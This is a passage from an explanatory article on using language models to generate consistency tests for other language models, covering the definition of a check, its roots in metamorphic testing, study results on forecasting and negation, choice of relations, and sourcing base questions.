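# Using language models to write consistency tests for other language models

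## What a generated consistency test is

A consistency test asks a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in words) two or more related questions and checks whether the answers could all be right together. It needs no answer key. In an example from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a model gives a probability of 0.5 that Donald Trump will win the US presidency and 0.7 that someone other than Trump will win it. The two events cannot both happen, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.2. At least one must be wrong. We can't tell which from the numbers alone, and both may be wrong, but the model's errors on the two questions must total at least 0.2, whatever the right probabilities are.

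A consistency test is *generated* when one language model writes the questions used to test another. Given a question about whether a candidate will win, the model writing the test might produce the negation, a paraphrase, or a question about what follows if the candidate wins. Researchers have built such tests for forecasts, question answering, and tasks like judging the sentiment of a review.

The method suits cases where there are no correct answers to check a model's answers against. The outcome of a forecast about 2028 will come too late. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have offended again. The best chess programs play so far above human level that no person can grade their judgment of a single position. Paleka and colleagues point out that testing a forecaster on past events instead is difficult without clear information about what the model read in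 training, and that some kinds of question have no suitable past events to use (questions about pandemics before 2020, for instance).

### The definition

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the questions, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for their true answers, and $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$ for the answers of the model. A *consistency check* has two parts. One is a relation $R$ among the questions, such as "$x_2$ is the negation of $x_1$". The other is a condition $S$ on answers, such as "the two probabilities sum to 1". The two parts make a valid check only if the relation guarantees the condition for the true answers:

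$$R(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Suppose that $R$ holds and that the model got every question right. Then $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$, so $S$ must hold for the model's answers too. So if $S$ fails for them, the model got at least one question wrong. The converse is false, since a model can satisfy $S$ with answers that are all false.

A *question set* (papers often say "tuple") is a group of questions connected by one relation. The *base question* is the one from which the others start, and a *violation* is a set of answers that breaks $S$. The condition need not be an equation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

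With forecasts, "true answer" could mean the outcome, which is either 1 or 0, or a good forecast, which may be 0.7. Paleka and colleagues therefore require $S$ to hold for every possible outcome and for the probabilities of a forecaster who has judged the remaining uncertainty correctly, a standard they apply to ten forecasting checks in all. Negation meets both requirements, because the values for an event and its negation sum to 1 whether they are 1 and 0 or 0.7 and 0.3.

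### Origins in software testing

The idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes how to find bugs in programs that have no *oracle*, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is correct. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But a correct program must report the same distance if the end points are swapped, and the distances from the start to any stop on the route and from that stop to the end must add up to the total. A tester can check both without knowing the shortest distance.

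Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, illustrate the same thing with a sine function. A program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3 degrees, which few people could check in their heads. The sine of 180 − 57.3 degrees should be the same, but the program returns 0.8402, so it has a bug. They also describe a faulty sine program that gave the right value at all five angles whose sines students learn at school. When they tested ten relations starting from those five angles, each angle exposed at least two violations. They add that a correct program must satisfy the relations, but a program that satisfies them may still be wrong.

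Metamorphic testing took a long time to reach language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found 44 papers that met their criteria, none from before 2018. They extracted 191 relations from these papers. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the attraction as economic, because a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs without hiring people to label them.

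### The 2023 study of superhuman models

Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing. Most earlier work dealt with answers that took a lot of work to obtain, but they wanted to test models in areas where the truth is beyond human knowledge. They chose chess, forecasting and legal judgment.

In chess, they tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, so the engine's evaluation should not change either. The evaluation runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On 200,000 such positions, it moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large failures are rare, but a directed search finds more of them. On a related check, where playing the engine's recommended move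 should leave its evaluation unchanged, eight times as much computation reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The forecasting experiment used 380 question sets, totalling 1,220 questions, to test the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The four checks were negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule. In the monotonicity check, the model predicts a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, for five different years. In the Bayes' rule check, the model gives the probabilities of two events $A$ and $B$ and of each conditional on the other, which must satisfy $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. Each check has its own violation score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.2 counts as a strong violation.

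| Check | Question sets | Origin of the questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | Pairs from Autocast, an existing dataset | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | Base questions from Autocast; three paraphrases of each by GPT-4, with a manual filter | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | People and GPT-4, with a manual filter | 42.0% | 16.0% |
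| Bayes' rule | 51 | People and GPT-4 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation explains only a small part of this. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, about 6% of the sets showed a strong violation, compared with roughly 30% when they used four paraphrases. There is more reason to doubt the Bayes' rule row. Its score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 already counts as strong, whereas the sum of the probabilities in a negation pair has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. This makes it risky to compare rows with each other, but comparing the two models within a row is safe. GPT-4 improved a lot on three checks but only a little on Bayes' rule.

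The first legal test used a small model fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether a case contained a violation of rights. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In the second test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. It refused bail to 78 suspects (5%) on their original records but granted it on worse ones.

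Language models wrote only some of this material. Ordinary program code rotated the chess boards. The altered suspects came from something close to a template, which changed a misdemeanour to a felony or raised the number of prior crimes and left everything else alone. GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased the facts of the human rights cases, and people then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. In forecasting, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and some of the monotonicity and Bayes' rule sets, working from human examples. A model may also have written some of the 175 negations, since Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), who introduced Autocast in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, negated some questions with an editing version of GPT-3 and checked the results by hand.

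These results are about models from early 2023, so the percentages can't be assumed to describe current systems, but the problem has persisted. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 newer models for the probability that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. One model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Contradictions were common across the models, though they were about 100 times larger in the least consistent model than in the most consistent one.

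### Soundness and completeness

A testing method is *sound* if every violation it reports is a real error, and *complete* if it finds every error. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, so they mainly used conditions that must always hold and accepted that they would find fewer errors.

Consistency tests can't catch every error, and results from Cho and colleagues give some idea of how many they miss. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 (a smaller open model), using labelled datasets so they could compare consistency checks with checks against the labels. In about 37% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong according to the label. The consistency check found a violation in some of these cases (roughly 10% of all tests) and passed the rest (27%). A model that gets a question wrong often gets the reworded question wrong in the same way. In another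 11% of the tests, the consistency check failed although the original answer was right, which often points to an error on the reworded input that checking the original answer against its label would miss.

Model-written questions can make a consistency test unsound. Inferring an error from a violation assumes that $R$ holds. A program guarantees this for a rotated chess board, and arithmetic guarantees it for the stock returns of Andrews and Sarkar, but nothing guarantees it when a language model writes "the same question in other words". One example set of paraphrases from Fluri and colleagues asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, but one paraphrase in the set asks about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties normally include the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give that version a higher probability, and the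 check would count that as a violation. The set had passed a manual filter, and Fluri and colleagues concede that they may have missed some unsound checks of this kind.

An *invalid set* is a question set whose questions lack the relation the test assumes, and the apparent violation it produces is a *false alarm*. An imprecise relation doesn't always make the test's result wrong. In the Trump example, the second question is not quite the negation of the first, because the election might not take place. The answers are still inconsistent, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events can't sum to 1.2. If the answers had summed to 0.9, whether they were inconsistent would have depended on the exact wording of the questions.

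Cho and colleagues measured how often violations are false alarms. They examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. They drew equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% describes an average combination, and one cannot simply multiply it by the overall violation rate of 18% to get the overall rate of real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper about the software behind the same experiments, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was faulty rewriting of the input. For example, when asked to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", Hermes 2 turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a different answer to that question is not clearly an error. The next most common cause was faulty comparison of the answers, which mainly affects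 tasks with free-form answers and is largely not a problem for forecasts, because probabilities are numbers.

### Who does what, and why a model writes

A generated test involves four roles. The *generator* writes the questions. The *verifier*, which may be a model or a person, checks that each question set has the relation it claims. The *tested model* answers the questions. The *scorer* decides whether the answers meet the condition. One system can fill more than one role. Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the question sets and another language model call to reject bad ones. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models they tested, and a formula scored the answers. Cho and colleagues used a small language model as the scorer to rate how similar two answers were, so the scorer could also make mistakes. When the same model writes and answers the questions, its blind spots may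 affect both.

The obvious reason to let a model write the tests, despite the false alarms, is volume. Fluri and colleagues produced 380 question sets for forecasting with a good deal of manual work. Paleka and colleagues gave nearly every forecaster they tested 5,000 sets, 500 for each of their ten checks, and built 3,000 more about events up to 2028.

Templates also limit variety. A template can put a new year into "How many people will have climbed Mount Everest by year X?", but it cannot do much else. A forecasting question in the style of Paleka and colleagues has a title, a paragraph that defines exactly what counts as a yes, and a date. Negating the question means reversing the paragraph as well as the title, which requires a generator that can handle ordinary prose on any subject.

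The last reason is freshness. A model that has memorised how events turned out will assign 1 to those that happened and 0 to those that didn't. Andrews and Sarkar note that its measured inconsistency would then be zero, so the test would reveal nothing about how it handles uncertainty. Asking about events after the end of its training data prevents this. Such questions also stay useful for a while. A year after Paleka and colleagues released their sets, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used them on a small model before and after training it to forecast, and found that violations had fallen by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, without needing to wait for the outcomes. Published question sets can end up in training data, but a builder who suspects this can run the generator again.

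## Choosing which relations to test

A suite can find only the contradictions that its relations rule out. Paleka and colleagues used ten relations, all rules of elementary probability. In the table below, $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are events and $f(P)$ is the probability the tested model gives to $P$. The symbols $\lnot$, $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "not", "and" and "or" (or both), and $Q \mid P$ means "$Q$, given that $P$ happens". The last column follows from the formulas if yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

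| Check | Condition on the probabilities | In words | With yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $f(P)+f(\lnot P)=1$ | An event and its opposite share all the probability | The two answers must differ |
| Paraphrase | $f(P)=f(Q)$, where $P$ and $Q$ mean the same | Rewording changes nothing | The two answers must match |
| Consequence | $f(P)\le f(Q)$, where $P$ implies $Q$ | An event is never likelier than something that follows from it | Yes to $P$ rules out no to $Q$ |
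| And-or | $f(P)+f(Q)=f(P\lor Q)+f(P\land Q)$ | The two events together weigh as much as "either" and "both" together | $P$ and $Q$ get as many yeses as "either" and "both" |
| And | $\max(f(P)+f(Q)-1,\,0)\le f(P\land Q)\le \min(f(P),f(Q))$ | "Both" is at most as likely as the less likely event, and two likely events must overlap | "Both" gets a yes exactly when $P$ and $Q$ each do |
| Or | $\max(f(P),f(Q))\le f(P\lor Q)\le \min(1,\,f(P)+f(Q))$ | "Either" is at least as likely as the likelier event and at most as likely as the sum | "Either" gets a yes exactly when $P$ or $Q$ does |
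| But | $f(P\lor Q)=f(P)+f(\lnot P\land Q)$ | "Either" splits into "$P$" and "$Q$ but not $P$" | "Either" gets a yes exactly when one part does, and the parts can't both get one |
| Cond | $f(P)\,f(Q\mid P)=f(P\land Q)$ | The chance of both is the chance of $P$ times the chance of $Q$ given $P$ | "Both" gets a yes exactly when $P$ and "$Q$ given $P$" do |
| Condcond | $f(P)\,f(Q\mid P)\,f(R\mid P\land Q)=f(P\land Q\land R)$ | The same for three events | "All three" gets a yes exactly when $P$ and the two conditionals do |
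| Expected evidence | $f(P)=f(P\mid Q)\,f(Q)+f(P\mid\lnot Q)\,(1-f(Q))$ | The chance of $P$ is the weighted average of its chances with and without $Q$ | $P$ gets the same answer as "$P$ given $Q$" if $Q$ got a yes, or "$P$ given not $Q$" if it got a no |

One of the expected-evidence sets contains four questions. The first two are whether the space industry will have annual revenues above $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. The other two repeat the revenue question, once on the condition that the Democrats win the House and once on the condition that they don't. If a model puts the probability of a Democratic win at 0.5, and the probability of the revenue target being met at 0.2 if they win and 0.1 if they don't, it must answer 0.15 to the unconditional revenue question to be consistent.

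A model whose probabilities are consistent can still fail the yes/no versions of some checks. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of two independent events, and so 0.36 to both happening. If it can answer only yes or no, it will say yes to each event but no to both happening, which fails the "and" check. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the check is sound, but each answer was the best bet on its own question. The three relations with only two questions (negation, paraphrase and consequence) still hold after rounding, except for ties at exactly 0.5. The other seven can all fail through rounding alone, so their yes/no versions are safer with questions about settled facts that the model can be expected to get right.

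### The constant-answer test

One way to judge a list of relations is to ask how a model would do if it gave the same answer to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. We worked through the other seven checks and found that the same forecaster also passes four of them ("consequence", "and-or", "and" and "or"), for a total of seven out of ten.

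The three failures are easy to verify. For `cond`, 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, but the model assigns 0.5 to "both". For `condcond`, the product is 0.125, and the model again assigns 0.5. For `but`, the probabilities of the two parts add up to 1, while the model assigns 0.5 to the whole.

Other constants do better. The next table also covers a model that always outputs 0 (always "no" in a yes/no test) and one that always outputs 1 (always "yes"). The last column gives the share of all possible yes/no answer patterns that satisfy the condition, which is the chance of passing by flipping coins.

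| Check | Always 0.5 | Always 0 (no) | Always 1 (yes) | Random yes/no answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| Paraphrase | pass | pass | pass | 50% |
| Consequence | pass | pass | pass | 75% |
| And-or | pass | pass | pass | 37.5% |
| And | pass | pass | pass | 50% |
| Or | pass | pass | pass | 50% |
| But | fail | pass | fail | 37.5% |
| Cond | fail | pass | pass | 50% |
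| Condcond | fail | pass | pass | 50% |
| Expected evidence | pass | pass | pass | 50% |

A model that answers 0 to every question passes nine of the ten checks and fails only *negation*. Six of the checks accept any constant answer. Of the other four, *negation* accepts only 0.5, *cond* and *condcond* accept only 0 and 1, and *but* accepts only 0, so a constant that passes *negation* fails the other three. A suite therefore needs *negation* to catch a model that always answers 0, and at least one of *but*, *cond* and *condcond* to catch one that always answers 0.5.

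This matters for real models too, because a model that gives low probabilities to a batch of unlikely events is close to one that always answers 0. If it gives 0.01 to $P$, to $Q$ given $P$, and to $P$ and $Q$ together, the cond check compares the product of the first two, 0.0001, with 0.01, and a tolerant scoring rule may ignore so small a gap. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) guarded against this in a test based on the same identity as expected evidence. He kept only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and in which the condition changed the correct answer by at least 0.10 to 0.15. Otherwise, he says, the models would have been trivially coherent.

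Some tests also allow "unknown" as an answer. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) gives their negation rule: true becomes false, false becomes true, and unknown stays unknown. A model that always answers "unknown" passes, just as the model that always answers 0.5 passes when the test uses probabilities. The paper separates cases where the premises settle nothing from cases where the model is only being cautious. The negation rule doesn't distinguish them, so test builders should also count how often the model answers "unknown".

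The constant-answer test is easy to pass. A forecaster that treats every base question as an independent coin flip, giving 0.5 to each single event, 0.25 to "both", 0.75 to "either", and so on, passes all ten checks without knowing anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues expect that consistency across a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That may be true of the forecasters people build, but the coin-flip example shows that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a forecaster has such a model.

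### Equalities and inequalities

Seven of the ten conditions are equalities, so any deviation breaks them. The conditions for consequence, "and" and "or" are inequalities, so wrong forecasts can still satisfy them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which is about reconciling forecasts that contradict each other in this way, uses a typical implication: a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%. Suppose that good forecasts would be 0.2 for the larger margin and 0.5 for the smaller one. A model that answers 0.45 and 0.5 is badly wrong about the larger margin but still passes, because 0.45 is less than 0.5.

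The slack in a relation can be measured by how often a model that picks its probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy it. Such a model satisfies *consequence* half the time, *and* and *or* one time in six each, and an exact equality almost never. For yes/no answers, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in "From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints", measure how informative a constraint is by minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of answer patterns that satisfy it. *Negation* and *paraphrase* score 1 bit. *Consequence* scores only 0.415 bits because three of the four patterns satisfy it, while *but* and *and-or* score 1.415. *And* and *or* have no slack with yes/no answers, because the answers to $P$ and $Q$ fix the answer to the compound question.

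The constant-answer test is still needed alongside informativeness. The paraphrase relation provides a full bit of information because random answers fail it half the time, but a model that always gives the same answer passes it.

Paleka and colleagues' results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, mostly fit this picture. On the question sets they built from prediction-market questions, o1-mini violated *consequence* in 27% of cases and *and* in 24%, compared with 58% for *negation*, 56% for *paraphrase* and 65% for *and-or*. (A violation here is an inconsistency at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.) But the room that a relation leaves for random answers can't explain all the differences. The *and* and *or* relations leave exactly the same amount, yet o1-mini violated *or* in 48% of cases, twice as often as *and*. It violated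 *condcond* in only 30%, even though that relation is an equality. How the model tends to answer also matters, and faults in the written questions may too.

The one advantage of slack is that it absorbs noise. A forecaster that gives 0.48 on one run and 0.50 on the next breaks every equality slightly, so equalities need a tolerance. With implications, a builder can control the slack by choosing how far apart the thresholds are. For the price of bitcoin, "above $220,000" and "above $200,000" leave much less slack than "above $220,000" and "above $50,000".

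### Pairs and larger sets

Checking questions in pairs is simpler and takes less compute than checking them in larger groups, but it misses some contradictions. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.9 to $P$, 0.9 to $Q$ and 0.1 to both being true. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together are not, because two events with a probability of 0.9 must both happen at least 0.8 of the time. Only a check on all three, such as the AND check, can catch this.

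Checking outcomes in pairs can also miss an inconsistency when the outcomes exclude each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists probabilities for three possible outcomes of the 2026 Brazilian general election, each from a different language model: 0.57, 0.32 and 0.42. No pair adds up to more than 1, but all three add up to 1.31. This doesn't show any one model contradicting itself, but a system that combined their answers would be incoherent.

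*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair of them is consistent. Its smallest example has three statements, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each true or false, and three claims: $A$ differs from $B$, $B$ differs from $C$, and $C$ differs from $A$. Any two of these claims can hold together. But if the first two hold, $A$ and $C$ are both the opposite of $B$, so they are equal and the third claim is false.

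The proof extends this to any number $N$ of variables, from three upwards. Each variable takes one of $N-1$ labels, and for every pair of variables there is a claim that their labels differ. This is like scheduling $N$ meetings in $N-1$ time slots with no two at the same time. Any two of the claims are easy to satisfy, but there aren't enough labels to satisfy them all. He and colleagues also describe a chain of claims that loops back to its start, in which reversing any single claim changes whether the whole set is consistent. A contradiction in such a chain doesn't show up in any smaller part of it.

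When a set of claims is inconsistent, the tester will want to know which ones conflict. The usual target is a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a group of claims that can't all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Another conflict in the same set may still have fewer claims. He et al. find a minimal unsatisfiable subset with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. It splits the claims into two halves and holds the second half fixed while it searches the first for the claims necessary to the contradiction. It then holds those claims fixed and searches the second half. Each search keeps halving its claims until no more can be removed. The other half has to be held fixed because a conflict may include claims from both halves, and each half can then be consistent by itself.

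If the judge never makes mistakes, the number of queries needed to find a conflict of $k$ claims among $N$ grows as $k \log N$. Checking every pair of 30 claims takes 435 queries and can't find a conflict that appears only when three claims are considered together. He and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which implies that any method guaranteed to identify a single conflict of three claims among 30 needs at least 12 queries in the worst case.

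The judge in their experiments was a language model, which makes mistakes. They gave it sets of roughly 30 claims and compared two methods. One was to ask the model directly for the largest consistent subset. The other was to run QuickXplain and then remove a few claims to break each conflict. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly, and 96% with the algorithm. On another, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better when asked directly than with the algorithm. All the conflicts in the first dataset were pairs, so the gain there shows that locating conflicts helps, but not that language models can recognise contradictions that exist only among three or more claims.

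He and colleagues need a model to judge consistency because their claims come from documents, where nobody has written down how the claims are related. A test suite is easier to check because it starts from known relations, so a program can check the answers against them. This also avoids a weakness of checking every pair with a model. As *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out, a single reported conflict marks the whole set as inconsistent. If a model wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of consistent pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 99% of consistent sets of 30 claims.

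### What still catches current models

Some relations may have become too easy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on implications between outcomes of one event, such as the two bitcoin thresholds above, and on whether they treated exclusive outcomes as exclusive. Most models did very well on both. Potash tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they almost always passed simple checks, such as whether their probabilities for $P$ and not-$P$ sum to 1.

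The harder part of his test still separated the models. In one type of item, he gives the model reports from several sources and each source's record of past accuracy. In separate calls, he then asks how likely a claim is, how likely it is that one of the sources is careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful or careless. The answers must fit together as in the expected-evidence check, but the model has to estimate how careful the source is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points near the middle of the scale. That comparison rests on fewer than 100 items. When the synthetic items stated every number, all seven models were close to perfectly consistent, so the difficulty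 lies more in making the judgments that go into the formula than in applying it.

Negation is still an unsolved problem for language models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the first answer was correct, the second answer differed from it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the model repeated its first answer, such as "Madrid" to both questions.

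| Model | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (lowest) | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B (highest) | 62.6% |

The questions came from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. Grammatical rules, not a language model, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into them. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether each new question was grammatical, unambiguous and a negation of the whole original question. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs of original and new questions, leaving 105,048. The models being tested received the two versions of a question in separate prompts.

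To answer a negated open question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to reject the answer it knows and come up with another, and there are countless right ones. Negating "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" only requires it to turn yes into no, which is the one right answer. Yoon and colleagues found that when models changed their answer to an open question, the new answer was still the right kind of thing, for example a city, in 87% to 98% of cases. The main problem was therefore that models failed to change their original answer. They changed it less often when they had been more confident in it, even though knowing that the answer is Madrid ought to make it easier to avoid.

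The condition needs no answer key, because no city can both be and not be the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues used one to locate the error, because if the first answer is correct, repeating it must be wrong. But using a key also limits the results to questions the models could answer, which were only about half for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

These figures call for some caution. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the question as a slip and answer what it thinks the person meant. GPT-5.6 Luna also filtered the questions and judged the answers, including its own. In a check on answers from a Gemma model, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of decisions about whether an answer was a repeat, so judging errors are unlikely to explain rates this low. No model appears in both this study and Potash's, so the difference in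 results could come partly from the models. Still, the two studies use negation in very different ways, and passing one version is poor evidence that a model will pass the other.

### A rule for choosing

The answer format narrows the choice most. For probabilities, negation and cond are the best starting point because together they catch every constant answer, and cond also tracks forecasting accuracy well. Expected evidence is worth adding if the tested models do well on those two, and implications with close thresholds are an inexpensive supplement. For yes/no answers, negation is essential because it is the only one of the ten relations that catches a model that always says no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound like an invitation to agree, and uses "Is it true that" and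 "Is it false that" instead. For free-form answers, paraphrase and the kind of negation that Yoon and colleagues tested are good choices because a scorer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

The choice also depends on the domain. Conditional questions suit forecasts, where the condition may or may not come true. They don't suit settled facts, because "$Q$ given $P$" has no outcome if $P$ is false, and Paleka and colleagues treat such a question as void. Negation, implication and compound questions work better for facts. A task like judging the sentiment of a review may have no events to combine, which leaves mainly changes to the input that should preserve the label, such as paraphrase.

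Among the relations that remain, the best choices are those the generator can write most reliably. A program can produce implications between numerical thresholds without a model, so errors can come only from the template. Negations and paraphrases need one rewritten question each, although even the careful rules of Yoon and colleagues produced many doubtful questions, mostly with "never". Compound questions are harder. Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that only the newest models could write detailed resolution criteria that matched "both" or "either". They could have avoided this by listing the two original questions and naming the operation, but feared that this unnatural format would change how forecasters behave. Because compound questions are hard to write, cond is usually a better choice than condcond, which closes the same gap but needs a third event and a longer compound question.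 Paleka and colleagues also suggest a comparative check that works with any two base questions and needs no compound question. The tester asks for the probabilities of two events, asks separately which is more likely, and checks whether the answers agree.

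## Collecting the base questions

Every question set starts from at least one base question, and a fault in that question carries over into everything written from it. Paleka and colleagues copied some base questions from forecasting sites and had a model write others from news articles or from topic tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA". The forecasting sites and news articles supply known outcomes, while topic tags can produce questions on any subject and any date, including events up to 2028.

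### What a question has to contain

Questions from all three sources have a title, a body (the paragraph that defines a yes) and a date. The tested model sees only the title and the body, so these have to agree. They conflict in one of the examples that Paleka and colleagues print. The title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the body defines a yes as a landing by 31 December 2030. A landing in June 2030 would be a no according to the title and a yes according to the body. If the generator negates the title and the tested model goes by the body, the result may be a false alarm.

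GPT-4o screened the questions from every source, checking that the title and body matched, the criteria were precise, and the question was about real events. The researchers also reviewed some generated questions by hand and used their corrections to improve the prompts. For example, the body of a question about facial recognition in the United Kingdom allowed reports from major news organisations and gave three as examples. The reviewer replaced the examples with a fixed list of six.

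### Forecasting sites

Paleka and colleagues took questions from Metaculus and Manifold, sites where people post questions about the future and forecast the answers. They chose questions that had resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and had been due to resolve in that period from the start. The second condition matters because the fact that a question resolved early can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who is told in 2025 that the question has resolved can rule out yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

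More than 500 human-written questions met the conditions, but only 242 passed the screening. These are enough for a large suite because they form 29,161 pairs, but sets that share a base question don't provide independent evidence.

The main advantage of these questions is that they aren't limited to what a generator would produce, though their topics reflect the interests of each site's users. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that Polymarket, a betting site, leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym today. Researchers often filter out personal questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters, but this also removes good questions that resolve too quickly to attract many people.

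The supply of questions with known outcomes is also limited, because they must have resolved after the tested model's training data ended. A builder can instead collect new questions continuously. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. The outcomes are known quickly, but the benchmark tests only very short-term forecasts.

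### Topic tags

To generate questions without a source text, Paleka and colleagues used a *few-shot prompt*, which shows the model some examples to imitate. Their prompt contained six forecasting questions, a category and some tags. Given the category "Space" and the tag "Russia", the model wrote a question about whether Russia would launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030.

The model first wrote only titles. The researchers removed duplicates using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. GPT-4o then wrote a body and a date for each remaining title. A consistency suite with duplicates counts the same contradiction more than once. It can also pair duplicates with each other, which turns "both $P$ and $Q$" into a repetition of $P$.

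Questions that differ only in a threshold can have almost identical embeddings, so similar embeddings don't prove that two questions are duplicates. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) therefore used embeddings only to group similar questions, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for duplicates within each group. They then compared 15 random pairs from each of 12 topics and found no duplicates. This is weak evidence that none remained, because a topic with 125 questions has 7,750 pairs, and a sample of 15 would usually miss a handful of duplicates.

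For the 2028 questions, Paleka and colleagues added a target date of 1 January 2028 and a creation date of 1 October 2024 to the prompt. Without the creation date, a model whose training data ended in 2023 might generate questions about events that had already happened when the questions were written. They produced 1,000 questions this way, and 900 passed the screening. Topic tags are the easiest way to get questions about distant events, but the generator may never produce questions on some topics.

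### News articles

The news route takes more work. The numbers below are for articles from July and August 2024.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles collected | 1,019 |
| Articles judged usable | 744 |
| Rough questions | 832 |
| Final questions | 221 |
| Questions after swapping entities | 4,763 |
| Questions with an outcome found online | 2,667 |

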